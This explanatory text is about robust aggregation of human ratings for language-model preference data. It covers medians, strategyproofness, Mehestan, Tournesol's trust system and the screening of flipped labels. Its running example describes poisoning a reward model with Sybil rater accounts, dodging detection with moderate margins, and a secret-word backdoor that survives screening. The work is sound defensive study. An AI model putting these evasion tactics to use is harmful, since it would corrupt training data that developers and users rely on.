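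None of these rules helps when a comparison has only one rater, because the mean, the median and the majority all equal that rater's label. If two raters disagree, the owner can see that something is wrong but can't tell which rater is right. An owner who collects one label per comparison has to use data from many comparisons together, for instance by learning each rater's preferences from their whole record and then taking the median across raters.

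### When exaggeration pays

Some false ratings come from ordinary raters who exaggerate to pull the result toward their own opinion. Suppose four raters give an answer 5, 5, 6 and 6, and a fifth sincerely thinks it deserves a 3. If the dataset's owner uses the mean, the result is 5.0 when the fifth rater reports 3 and 4.6 when she reports 1. With the median, the result is 5 either way, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

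A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. *The Limits of Tolerance* (Miller, 2026) explains that the economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a rule for choosing a single number can have this property if raters have single-peaked preferences. Each rater then has one favourite result and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. The median is strategyproof under these preferences. If it is above a rater's favourite, her honest rating is already below the median, so lowering her rating changes nothing, and raising it either changes nothing or moves the median further from her favourite.

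Preferences are not always single-peaked. Suppose the owner deletes answers that score 2 or less. A rater may want an answer to score 6 but prefer a 2 to a 4, because a 4 would keep a mediocre answer in the dataset. If the other two raters give 2 and 4, her honest 6 produces a median of 4, while a false 1 produces a median of 2, so she gains by lying.

Panels with an even number of raters can also bring back the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose three raters give 4, 6 and 6, and a fourth thinks the answer deserves a 5. If the owner averages the two middle ratings, her honest 5 gives 5.5, but a false 4 gives the 5 she wants. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, mention always taking the lower of the two middle values instead. Her honest rating would then give a 5.

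Strategyproofness gives limited protection against the storage company. The company wants any answer that recommends its service to end up with a 7, whatever the answer's quality. Under the median, its best strategy is to report 7, which is poisoning even though it sincerely reflects the company's preference.

### Trimming in a real competition

A trimmed mean falls between these two cases, because a rating can affect the result even when the owner drops it. Suppose five raters give 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and a sixth rater thinks the answer deserves a 5. If the owner drops the highest and lowest ratings, the result is 5.25 when she reports her honest 5. If she reports 7 instead, the owner drops her rating, but both 6s now count and the result rises to 5.5. Reporting 6 would have the same effect, so she gains nothing by going higher than 6.

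Trimming might also make raters more honest if they don't want their scores thrown out. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, tested this on 29,383 scores given by judges in freeski halfpipe. Until the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each run from 0 to 100 and all their scores counted. From then on, there were usually six judges, and the organisers dropped the highest and lowest scores.

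| | Without trimming | With trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Extra points from a judge of the skier's own country | 0.365 | 0.125 |
| The same in men's finals | 0.635 | 0.105 |
| The same in women's finals | 0.477 | 0.468 |

These figures are based on the judges' scores before trimming, so they exclude its benefit. With trimming, the remaining favouritism was too small to distinguish from zero. But the overall fall of 0.24 points has a standard error of 0.17, so it could be chance. The fall was statistically significant in men's finals, while there was almost no change in women's finals.

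Krumer and colleagues calculate that adding a sixth judge could explain a reduction of at most 20%, much less than the 66% they found. An automatic alert that warned the head judge about outlying scores from the 2019/20 season onwards is harder to rule out as a cause, though the researchers found that scores for the same run did not become more alike afterwards. Halfpipe judges are also named, and everyone can see which scores the organisers dropped, so they have more reason to change their behaviour than anonymous raters who never learn what happened to their ratings.

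Krumer and colleagues also summarise two laboratory experiments on dividing a budget between projects. In one, people voted sincerely more often under the median than under the mean. In the other, people always misreported, but their reports moved closer to their true preferences as trimming increased.

### Raters who give several scores

Taking a separate median for each quality can produce a combination of scores that no rater supports. Suppose three raters score an answer for accuracy, clarity and tone, and each gives a 7 for a different quality and a 1 for the other two. The median for each quality is 1, even though every rater thought the answer was excellent in some way. The geometric median is 3 for each quality.

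To calculate a geometric median, a computer starts from the mean and measures how far each rater's scores are from it. It then takes a new average, weighting each rater by 1 divided by that distance, and repeats both steps from the new average until the result stops changing. Raters far from the others therefore get little weight, even if none of their individual scores looks unusual.

Separate medians can even reverse a preference between two answers:

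| | Score for A | Score for B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 6 | B |
| Rater 3 | 6 | 1 | A |
| Median | 5 | 3 | A |

Two of the three raters prefer B, but A has the higher median. If the owner needs to know which answer is better, it is safer to ask raters that directly, or to calculate the difference between each rater's two scores before combining them.

Dietrich and List give an example in which three economists each estimate a country's productivity per worker, number of workers and total output. Each economist's estimate of total output equals their productivity estimate times their estimate of the number of workers. But the median productivity (€106,000) times the median number of workers (26 million) is €2,756 billion, while the median total output is €2,900 billion. The averages of the three quantities don't satisfy this equation either.

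They prove that when three or more judgements depend on each other in this way, no rule for combining ratings can at once treat all raters equally, be neutral between competing sets of judgements, accept any consistent ratings, always return a consistent result and prevent manipulation. The geometric median fails the last condition. Because it combines all of a rater's scores, she can sometimes shift the accuracy result in the direction she wants by misreporting her opinion of the answer's clarity.

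Miller considers raters who each state a range of acceptable political views for a language model's answers. Suppose three raters accept 1 to 6, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5 on a left-right scale. A majority accepts positions from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 5 but rejects those in between, which makes little sense. Taking the medians of the lower and upper limits separately gives a single range, 2 to 5. Miller notes that this rule is strategyproof under an extended version of single-peaked preferences.

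### Tests on panels of AI judges

RoPoLL (Robust Panel of LLM Judges) replaces the mean with the geometric median when several language models score the same answer. Acharya and colleagues tested it with 13 models on three datasets, mostly in panels of three. They replaced between 0% and 50% of the individual scores with false ones and measured the typical distance from the reference scores (the root-mean-square error). On HelpSteer 2, where scores run from 0 to 4, the results included these:

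| False scores | Error with the mean | Error with the geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, each quality set at random to the minimum or maximum | about 1.45 | 1.18 |
| 40%, wild numbers often far outside the scale | 4,951 | 9.2 |

The first result is more useful. The second illustrates the mean's breakdown point, but an estimate that is off by 9.2 on a five-point scale is also useless, and a dataset owner could prevent both errors by rejecting impossible scores.

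The geometric median's advantage over the mean was much smaller for other kinds of false scores. When the researchers replaced scores with zeros or with the mirror image of the correct score, the two methods' errors differed by at most 0.3. When they added harmless noise around the correct score, the mean did slightly better. With no false scores, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. Taking a separate median for each quality worked about as well as the geometric median, except when each quality was set at random to an extreme.

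In a panel of three, any of these medians can withstand only one false score. If each score has a 30% chance of being false, 22% of panels contain two or three. Acharya and colleagues chose the false scores separately for each judge and answer, so the tests provide little evidence about attackers who coordinate or target one topic. Their main results leave out the trimmed mean, but dropping one score from each end of a panel of three gives the same result as taking separate medians.

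Adding more models may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of $N$ judges have an average correlation of $\gamma$, a panel without attackers is only as precise as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\gamma}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.49, the average in two of the three datasets, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones and 13 are worth 1.9. This probably understates the value of a larger panel. The researchers measured the correlation between scores, and scores also correlate when judges correctly recognise the same good answers. Still, in their tests on HelpSteer 2, a fourth judge brought little improvement.

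### When the unusual ratings are sincere

The two ratings of 1 in the first example could have come from honest people. Perhaps following the answer's instructions deletes photos on one model of phone, and only two of the seven raters own that model. The numbers are the same as in the attack, so the median is still 5 and does not reflect their warning.

Majority voting can nearly erase a minority's views across a whole dataset. Suppose 15% of raters prefer one kind of answer, everyone else prefers another, and seven randomly chosen raters decide each comparison by majority vote. The minority would win only about 1.2% of comparisons. If the dataset's owner recorded the share of votes instead, the minority's preference would receive 15% on average, but an attacker with the same number of accounts would have just as much influence.

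The owner should therefore keep the individual ratings and look at those the combined score hides. If several raters give the same answer an unusually low score, the owner can send the answer and any written reasons to an expert instead of relying on the median.

When missing a danger is worse than losing a good answer, the owner can use a rating ranked below the median. Dietrich and List point out that such rules also give raters no reason to exaggerate. For example, taking the second-lowest of seven safety ratings lets any two raters block an answer, which would have caught the deleted photos. It would also let two of the storage company's accounts block a competitor's answer, but if the company controls six of 200 accounts and raters are assigned at random, only about 1.5% of panels would include two or more of them.

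## Combining raters who judged different comparisons

A median needs at least three ratings of the same answer, but many preference datasets hold only one judgement of each pair of answers. On compar:IA, a public website run by the French government, people write their own prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers. The site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (2026). Two people rarely write the same prompt and receive the same two answers, so nearly every vote must be the only one on its pair.

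Collecting several opinions on each comparison takes a lot of labelling. *MER 2026* (2026) describes a challenge on recognising emotions in videos, which offers 2,096 training comparisons with one rater each and only 574 with a majority vote. For the test set, the organisers had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs and kept the 380 on which the three reached a consensus, so each comparison they kept took about eight labels.

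The alternative is to estimate each rater's preferences from all their labels, and then combine these estimates instead of the labels. A rater who gives 3,000 false labels then distorts only one of the 200 estimates, however many comparisons they covered.

### A median that starts from zero

Allouah and co-authors studied this problem for raters who each score a few items out of a very large number, such as videos or scientific papers. As Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, point out, some items may have no honest ratings at all. The ordinary median of such an item is whatever the attacker reports. Their quadratically regularised median adds a penalty for moving away from zero:

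$$\text{QrMed}_L = \arg\min_z \left( \frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z-\theta_n| \right)$$

Here $\theta_n$ is rater $n$'s score for the item, and the sum includes only raters who scored it. The number $L$ controls how much influence one rater can have. As $L$ grows, the penalty shrinks and the result approaches the ordinary median.

Suppose $L$ is 1, three honest raters give an item 2, and six attackers give it 10. If the result $z$ is between 2 and 10, raising it slightly moves it away from three scores and towards six, so the total distance falls at a rate of 6 − 3 = 3. The penalty rises at a rate of $z/L = z$. The two rates are equal at $z = 3$, so the result is 3, whereas the ordinary median of these nine scores is 10.

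Removing any one rater changes an item's result by at most $L$, because each rater pulls on the result with a strength of at most 1, however extreme their score, while the penalty's resistance grows by 1 each time the result moves by $L$. So $F$ attackers can move an item's result by at most $F \times L$. In the example the limit is 6, but the attackers only moved the result from 2 to 3 because three honest raters were pulling the other way. If no honest rater had scored the item, the attackers would have moved the result from 0 to 6.

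The price of this protection is that items with few ratings stay close to zero. When $n$ raters all give an item the same positive score, the result is either that score or $nL$, whichever is smaller. A smaller $L$ limits attackers more tightly but requires more honest raters:

| $L$ | Three honest raters give 2 | Six attackers then add scores of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
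| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 |
| No penalty (ordinary median) | 2 | 10 |

With an $L$ of 0.1, the attackers bring the result closer to the honest score, because at that setting three raters are too few to lift an item to 2. The penalty also raises low scores. If one person notices that an answer is dangerous and gives it −5, the result with an $L$ of 1 is only −1. An owner screening for dangerous answers should look at the individual scores.

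The limit applies to each item separately, so one attacker can move a thousand items by $L$ each. Like a cap on labels, it also applies to each account, so an attacker can get around it with Sybil accounts.

### Putting raters on the same scale

Combining scores only makes sense if a 2 from one rater means the same as a 2 from another. When all raters score the same items, the dataset's owner can rescale each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1. This goes wrong when raters score different items, because the best item one rater scored may be only the third best of those another scored. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method can avoid the problem if it rescales each rater's scores without using the other raters' scores.

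Their algorithm, Mehestan, aligns raters by using the items that they have both scored. In an example from the paper, four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the raters score the first three items and half score the last three. Everyone agrees on the true scores but reports them on a different scale:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 reports | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
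| Group 2 reports | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Group 1, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | – |
| Group 2, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | – | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Group 1 after alignment | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | – |
| Group 2 after alignment | – | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

After the simple rescaling, item 3 has a perfect score from group 1 and item 4 has a perfect score from group 2, although item 4 is better. Mehestan starts with this rescaling and then compares the gaps between scores. Both groups have a gap of 0.67 between items 2 and 3, so neither group's scores need stretching. (A rater who had scored only items 2 and 3 would have a gap of 1, which Mehestan would shrink to 0.67 to match the other raters.) Group 2's scores for the shared items are 0.33 lower than group 1's, so Mehestan then moves group 1's scores down by 0.17 and group 2's up by 0.17. The two groups now agree on the shared items,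 and Mehestan takes the regularised median of each item's scores.

Alignment gives attackers another way to do damage, because their scores help determine how far Mehestan stretches and shifts other raters' scores. Mehestan therefore combines the suggested adjustments with an average that cuts off extreme values. The cutoff is tight when there are few raters, and the average becomes an ordinary mean when there are enough. Every stage uses only a seventh of the permitted influence, so an attacker's total effect on an item, including through other raters' scales, stays within $L$.

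If honest raters agree on everything but scale, and every two raters share at least one pair of items that each scored differently, Mehestan recovers their common preferences once the number of raters per item exceeds

$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest difference between true scores}}{\text{smallest difference between true scores}}\right)^2$$

In the example, the largest difference is 4 and the smallest is 1, so $N_0$ is 128 with an $L$ of 1 and 1,280 with an $L$ of 0.1. That many raters are enough for the guarantee, though fewer may be enough in practice. Allouah and colleagues suspect that the guarantee can't be extended very far. They conjecture that no method with a fixed limit on each rater's influence can always recover a preference held by most raters when the others disagree.

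In simulations with 150 raters and 300 items, Mehestan recovered the true scores well when raters scored enough items, while rescaling each rater's scores separately and taking the median did not. When raters scored very few items, the simpler method did better, probably because too few raters had items in common. In another test, honest raters scored about 8% of the items and attackers scored all of them. Setting $L$ to 0.1 made Mehestan much more resistant to the attackers than it was with no limit, and reduced accuracy only slightly when there were no attackers. The simulations were easier than a real dataset because the honest raters never disagreed and the attackers all submitted the same random scores instead of targeting particular items.

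### How Tournesol combines its users

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos to produce public recommendations. It uses Solidago, an open-source library that includes Mehestan, to combine their judgements. The project is still active and updated its browser extension in May 2026. According to the library's download page, Tournesol's *Solidago*, the platform uses this library. The settings below are the defaults in the library's documentation, Tournesol's *Pipeline*, so the live site may use different ones.

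Solidago first assigns each user a trust score. As Tournesol's *Trust propagation* explains, some users are trusted in advance, for example because of their email domain, and start with a score of at least 0.8. Everyone else starts at 0. Users can then vouch for each other, and trust spreads through these vouches up to a maximum score of 1 per person. The method is a variant of PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by their links.

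A user can pass on at most 80% of their own trust. Solidago also treats every user as vouching for an imaginary "sink" that counts as five people, and the trust sent there disappears. A user with a trust of 0.8 who vouches for one person therefore gives that person 0.8 × 0.8 / 6, or about 0.11. If the user vouches for five people, each gets 0.8 × 0.8 / 10, or 0.064. Without the sink, each of the five would get only a fifth of what one person would get alone, so users would have a reason to vouch for as few people as possible.

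These rules limit how much trust Sybil accounts can gain. Suppose the storage company has one account that is trusted in advance and creates any number of others, which all vouch for each other. Because only 80% of trust is passed on at each step, the group's total trust cannot exceed 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4 unless somebody outside the group vouches for a member. That is as much trust as five people with accepted email addresses have. The rules do not protect against bribery, because a bribed user keeps the trust they earned honestly.

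Next, Solidago learns a score for every video a user has compared, using only that user's comparisons. It uses a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that accounts for how strongly the user prefers one video to the other. It also assumes in advance that scores are not far from zero, which limits how far one extreme comparison can push two scores apart. With the default setting, a single comparison at half strength puts two videos about 1.7 points apart, and one at full strength about 9.9. Exaggeration therefore has a large effect on a user's own scores, and Solidago relies on later steps to reduce that effect.

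A user's voting right on a video depends on their trust and on who else has judged it. To give newcomers some influence, Solidago raises the voting rights of users with little trust to a common minimum, but limits the total it adds on each video to 2 plus 10% of the combined trust of everyone who judged it. It also halves the voting right of users who keep their judgement private.

| Who judged the video | Voting rights of trusted users | Voting rights of untrusted users |
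|---|---|---|
| 10 users with a trust of 0.8, and 50 with none | 8 | 2.8 in total, or 0.056 each |
| 10 users with a trust of 0.8, and 500 with none | 8 | 2.8 in total, or 0.0056 each |
| 1 user with a trust of 0.8, and 6 with none | 0.8 | 2.08 in total, or 0.35 each |
| 2 users with no trust | 0 | 2 in total, or 1 each |

An attacker gains nothing by going from 50 fake accounts to 500. But on a video that few trusted people have judged, a handful of new accounts can hold most of the votes. Solidago bases trust on identity and vouching, whereas the reputation weights described earlier depend on how accurate someone's past judgements were.

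Solidago then uses Mehestan to put users on a common scale. It first aligns a reference group of up to 100 active users with each other, then aligns everyone else to that group. It then moves the zero point so that about 15% of scores lie below it, which means the pull towards zero leaves a video with few ratings near the bottom of the range instead of in the middle. Solidago also rescales the scores so that most are within 1 of the middle. With its default $L$ of 0.1, a video needs at least ten full votes to reach a score of 1.

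To combine the users' scores for a video, Solidago uses a regularised 20th percentile instead of the median, then converts the result to a scale from −100 to 100. The low percentile means that a video does well only if most voters like it. A group needs more than 80% of the voting rights to raise a video's score against everyone else's judgement, but only a little over 20% to keep it low. This may be a sensible tradeoff for a site that wants to avoid recommending bad videos, but it would also help a company that wants to suppress a rival's product. The 50 untrusted accounts in the table have 26% of the voting rights, so they could lower a competitor's score.

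### When nobody has judged the same answer

Solidago works for Tournesol because many people compare the same videos. It could also work for a leaderboard, where many people judge the same models. But in a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison. Mehestan would therefore have no shared items for aligning raters' scores, and each answer's score would come from a single rater.

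To combine raters who judged different comparisons, the owner has to predict what each rater would think of answers they haven't seen. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) does this by describing each answer with a list of features, $\phi$, and each rater with a list of weights, $\theta$. An answer's value to a rater is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for it, so a rater who gives brevity a weight of 2 cares about it twice as much as one who gives it a weight of 1. The owner estimates each rater's weights from their comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula.

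The raters in this model lie because they want the finished assistant to suit them. One of the paper's examples shows why averaging encourages lying. The paper doesn't name the two features, but suppose they are detail and brevity. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for brevity. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about brevity, each with a weight of 1.

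| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest (detail 1, brevity 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, honest (detail 0, brevity 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1, lying (detail 1, brevity −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if rater 1 lies | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Rater 1 gets answer B by pretending to dislike brevity, and rater 2 gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that raters can benefit from this kind of lie under two existing methods for learning from raters with different preferences. Under one of them, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating the importance of a feature that nobody really cares about.

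### Why a perfect defence can be worse than the attack

Strategyproof methods, which never reward raters for lying, exist but can perform very badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ raters and no further assumptions, every such method sometimes delivers at most $1/k$ of the average satisfaction that the best possible assistant would. With 200 raters, that is 0.5%, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help.

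The proof uses a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. In the paper's version, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Any strategyproof training method would have to do the same when choosing among answers.

Suppose the method always follows one rater out of 200. She values answer Y at 1 and answer X at 0.99, so the method picks Y. Everyone else values X at 1 and Y at 0. The average satisfaction is 1/200, although choosing X would have made it almost 1. If the method instead always chooses between the same two answers, both may be worthless to everybody while a third is excellent. Picking a rater at random can fail in the same way as always following one, because each of the 200 could slightly prefer to X a different answer that only they like.

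This is a worst case, and ordinary raters may agree enough for a strategyproof method to do much better. Still, an owner should be suspicious of any claim that a training method is both strategyproof and always close to the best result, unless the person making it also states their assumptions about the raters and the answers.

### Taking the median of people's preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by adding assumptions and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first estimates each rater's weights separately, choosing the ones that make the rater's labels most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE). Around each estimate it draws a confidence set, a range of weights consistent with the rater's labels. It then takes the median for each feature under every combination of weights within those sets, which gives a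 range of possible medians. Finally, it picks the assistant whose worst result across that range is best.

For example, suppose one feature is whether an answer recommends a paid product, and the confidence ranges for three raters' weights on it are 0.2 to 0.6, −0.3 to 0.5 and −0.9 to −0.1. The median weight could then be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5. Recommending more products could therefore displease the middle rater, but so could recommending fewer, so the cautious choice is to do neither. If more comparisons narrowed the second rater's range to between 0.1 and 0.3, the median would lie in the same range, and the method would choose an assistant that recommends more products.

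The median limits what a rater can gain by exaggerating a weight, as it does with ordinary ratings. If the pool is large and honest weights are normally distributed, the storage company's six accounts out of 200 could move the median by only about 0.04 standard deviations.

This removes the incentive to lie only if the assistant can adjust every feature independently. In the paper's terms, the achievable combinations of features must form a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions. Each feature then has its own vote, so a rater can't gain on detail by lying about brevity.

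Real answers don't have this freedom, because adding detail usually makes an answer longer. Suppose the assistant can only give answer A or answer B from the earlier example, and three raters have these weights:

| | Detail | Brevity | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Rater 3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Median if everyone is honest | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
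| Median if rater 1 claims a weight of 2 for detail | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

When the raters report honestly, the result is A, which two of the three prefer. Rater 1 changes the result to B by exaggerating how much she cares about detail. The median doesn't prevent this because the assistant can only add detail by giving up brevity.

### Would it work for a language model?

The method also needs enough data from every rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that what a rater can gain by lying is at most proportional to

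$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic terms. Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, and $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly rater $i$'s comparisons cover the different ways the assistant could behave. Ordinary guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset only require good coverage of the best assistant's behaviour. This one requires coverage of everything, because a lie could push the assistant in any direction. Raters can't change $\kappa_i$ through their labels, since it depends only on the comparisons they receive. The owner can improve it by choosing varied comparisons and assigning them at random, but loses this control if raters write their own prompts.

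The resulting assistant may also fall short of the best possible one. If all raters are honest, the shortfall is at most proportional to the sum of two quantities, leaving out logarithms and coverage. One is $\sqrt{d/k}$, which reflects the difference between the median rater and the average. The other is $k\sqrt{d/n}$, which reflects errors in estimating each rater's weights. Here are both for a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, with the constants left out:

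| Features | Raters | Comparisons per rater | $\sqrt{d/k}$ | $k\sqrt{d/n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 20,000 | 1.4 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 200 | 500 | 0.22 | 28 |
| 4,096 | 200 | 500 | 4.5 | 572 |

If satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, a bound above 1 is uninformative, so none of these rows would offer a useful guarantee if the constants were around 1. With 200 raters and 10 features, reducing the second quantity to 0.1 would take 40 million comparisons per rater. The method could do far better than its guarantee, but the paper supports it with proofs, not with trials on a language model.

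The assumption of linear rewards is more realistic than it sounds. A reward model usually computes its score as a weighted sum of numbers, or features, from inside a language model. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 4,096 of these features, as in the last row of the table. But developers normally train the rest of the model too, which changes the features. Someone who froze them would still have to estimate 4,096 weights from a rater's 500 comparisons, or from 67 for the median rater in Zhang and colleagues' dataset. The individual features also have no obvious meaning, and describing the same answers with a different but equivalent set of features could change the median. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear rewards, and models that can't produce every possible behaviour, to future work.

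An owner could instead choose ten features that people understand, such as length, accuracy and whether the answer names a company. This needs much less data, but it leaves out anything the owner didn't think of. If no feature separates backups from other topics, the method can't learn any preference specific to backups, whether it's an honest one or a rater's habit of always preferring the storage service.

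Even with the right features, the guarantee is too weak to deter the storage company. With 10 features and 500 comparisons, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 0.14. If backups make up 1% of prompts and the company cares only about those, it can gain at most 0.01, so a limit of around 0.14 allows a completely successful attack. The median still protects the dataset because the company controls only six of the 200 raters, which leaves the median among the honest ones.

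An owner can keep that protection without estimating each rater's preferences separately. For example, the owner could divide the 200 raters into 20 groups of ten, train an ordinary reward model on each group's 5,000 comparisons, and use the median of the 20 reward margins when comparing two answers. The storage company's six accounts could be in at most six groups, and the company would need ten groups to control the median. This method isn't guaranteed to be strategyproof, and each reward model would be less accurate because it is trained on a twentieth of the data, including only about 50 comparisons about backups.

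A corrupt labelling vendor that supplies 60 of the 200 raters would have someone in nearly every group if the owner assigned raters to groups at random. If the owner keeps the vendor's raters together, they fill only six groups, and the other 14 can outvote them.

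## Finding comparisons with anomalous margins and limiting their effect

Dividing raters into groups limits how far a few dishonest accounts can move the result, but their false labels stay in the dataset. The dataset's owner can look for these labels by checking the margins of each comparison. A false label may have an unusual stated margin (how strongly the rater claims to prefer the chosen answer) or an unusual reward margin (how much higher the reward model scores the chosen answer than the rejected one). The owner can then review or remove the comparison, or train in a way that reduces its effect.

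### Unusual stated margins

Suppose raters choose between "slightly better" and "much better", and the storage company's rater normally picks "much better" on a fifth of her comparisons. The chance that she would pick it on all five of her comparisons about backups by luck is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But with 200 raters and 100 topics, the owner runs 20,000 tests of this kind, so about six results will look just as odd even if every rater is honest. There will be more if some topics have clearer answers.

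The second check avoids that problem by comparing her with people who judged the same pair. The owner writes each stated margin as a number, from +2 for "A is much better" to −2 for "B is much better", and subtracts the median of the other raters' numbers from hers. If two others say A is slightly better and she says B is much better, the difference is −2 − 1 = −3. One large difference means little, so the owner should average the differences for each rater and topic. This check needs at least two other ratings of the same pair, and it fails if her accomplices supplied them.

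A rater can avoid looking extreme by always choosing "slightly better". This reduces her influence if the developer uses stated margins the way Meta did for Llama 2, but not if the developer keeps only the direction of each preference. With Meta's method, her label's pull on two answers with equal scores falls from 0.95, at the strongest level, to 0.73. Both checks will also flag honest people with strong views, such as a nurse who marks dangerous medical advice as much worse, so an unusual stated margin is only a reason to look more closely.

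### Screening labels with a reward model

A reward margin is available for every comparison, even if only one person judged it. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on other data, ideally from different raters.
2. Score both answers in each suspect comparison and calculate the reward margin of the rater's label.
3. Calculate the margins of some trusted comparisons too, and set the threshold so that an acceptable share of them, such as 5%, falls below it.
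4. Send the labels below the threshold to experts who don't know what the rater chose.
5. Keep the label if the experts find it defensible, reverse it if they clearly prefer the other answer, and remove the comparison if they think neither answer is usable.

A negative margin alone isn't suspicious. Rando and Tramèr's reward model agreed with honest labels 73% of the time, so the other 27% had negative margins. Suppose also that the margins of honest labels are normally distributed, and that a false label reverses the honest choice on a typical comparison. A threshold that flags 5% of honest labels would then catch 34% of the false ones, and one that flags 1% would catch 14%.

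Gold questions are convenient as trusted comparisons, but they tend to be clear, so honest labels on them have high margins. If the model agrees with 90% of the trusted labels and the owner sets the threshold at the lowest 5% of their margins, the threshold will flag 16% of honest labels on ordinary comparisons. The owner should have trusted people label an ordinary sample, including close calls.

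Experts should also review labels before anyone reverses them. When a well-calibrated reward model scores A three points above B, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 4.7% of honest raters will still choose B. Among 10,000 such comparisons, automatically reversing the labels that favor B would overwrite about 470 honest choices.

### Where the flagged labels cluster

When the storage company's six raters write their own prompts, they submit 300 false labels about backups, and everyone else submits 970 honest ones. Across all 100,000 comparisons, the 5% threshold flags about 101 of the false labels and 4,985 honest ones. Experts would need 339 hours to review these at four minutes each, and only one in 50 would be false. Applied only to the comparisons about backups, the same threshold flags 101 false labels and 49 honest ones, which would take ten hours to review.

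The owner can count flagged labels by topic, without guessing the topic in advance. The threshold flags about 12% of the labels on backups, compared with 5% elsewhere, and with 1,270 labels this difference is far too large to be chance. The owner still needs to investigate it, because a reward model may be worse at judging some topics. Counting by rater also works, but less well. Each company rater has about 39 flagged labels out of 500, while an honest rater has 25 on average and rarely more than 37.

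When the owner assigns prompts at random, the company can falsify the labels of only about 30 comparisons about backups. The threshold then flags 5.9% of the comparisons on that topic, which looks like ordinary variation.

### When the reward model has learned the poison

All of this assumes that the reward model has not learned from the attacker, because training fits the scores to false labels as well as honest ones. Rando and Tramèr's reward model, after training on data with 5% poison, agreed with honest labels on only 28% of prompts containing the secret word. Using such a model to screen labels on the attacked topic, with the same normal distribution and threshold as before, would give these results:

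| Reward model used for screening | False labels flagged | Honest labels on the same topic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data (agrees with 73% of honest labels on the topic) | 34% | 5% |
| Has learned the attack (agrees with 28%) | 5% | 33% |

An owner who removed the flagged labels in the second case would strengthen the attack.

A large model can also memorise individual labels. In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, on preferences derived from Amazon product ratings, a small neural network's predictions matched 100% of its training labels. None therefore had a negative margin, and screening them with the same network would have found nothing. The owner should score only labels that the model hasn't trained on.

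One way to do this without outside data is to split the 200 raters into five groups, train a model on four and use it to score the fifth, then repeat for each group. This stops the model from memorising the labels of the raters it scores, but it does little against collusion. If the company's six accounts are spread at random, the model that scores any one of them has trained on about four of the other five. Grouping raters by vendor or joining date may keep more accomplices in the same group. A model trained on data from a separate source is safer still, provided those data cover similar prompts.

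### Three defences against flipped labels

The main test of screening on preference data is a 2024 study in which Wu and colleagues flipped labels in four settings, then tried to undo the damage with defences developed for ordinary classification.

The first defence looks for spectral outliers. The researchers put the winning answer first in every pair, joined the numerical descriptions of the two answers into one list, and treated each pair as a point in space. The defence then finds the direction in which the points vary most and removes those that lie furthest out along it. A flipped pair consists of two ordinary answers in the wrong order, so it may not lie far out.

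The second defence trains a model, removes the comparisons with the highest loss and trains again. A comparison's loss rises as its reward margin falls, so this is the margin check using a model already trained on the poisoned data. The researchers removed 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped, but a real owner wouldn't know how many were flipped. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons with 300 flips, the owner would remove 450. Even with a clean reward model and the normal distribution used above, those 450 would include only about 24 of the false labels, because the 99,700 honest labels include so many outliers.

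The third, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels and then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the original ones. It comes from differential privacy, a way of limiting how much any single record can affect a result. If changing one label can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, changing $k$ labels can multiply it by up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With 300 false labels and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, that factor is $e^{300}$, which is too large to meaningfully limit the labels' effect. ALIBI may still help in practice, but its privacy guarantee provides little protection against this many false labels.

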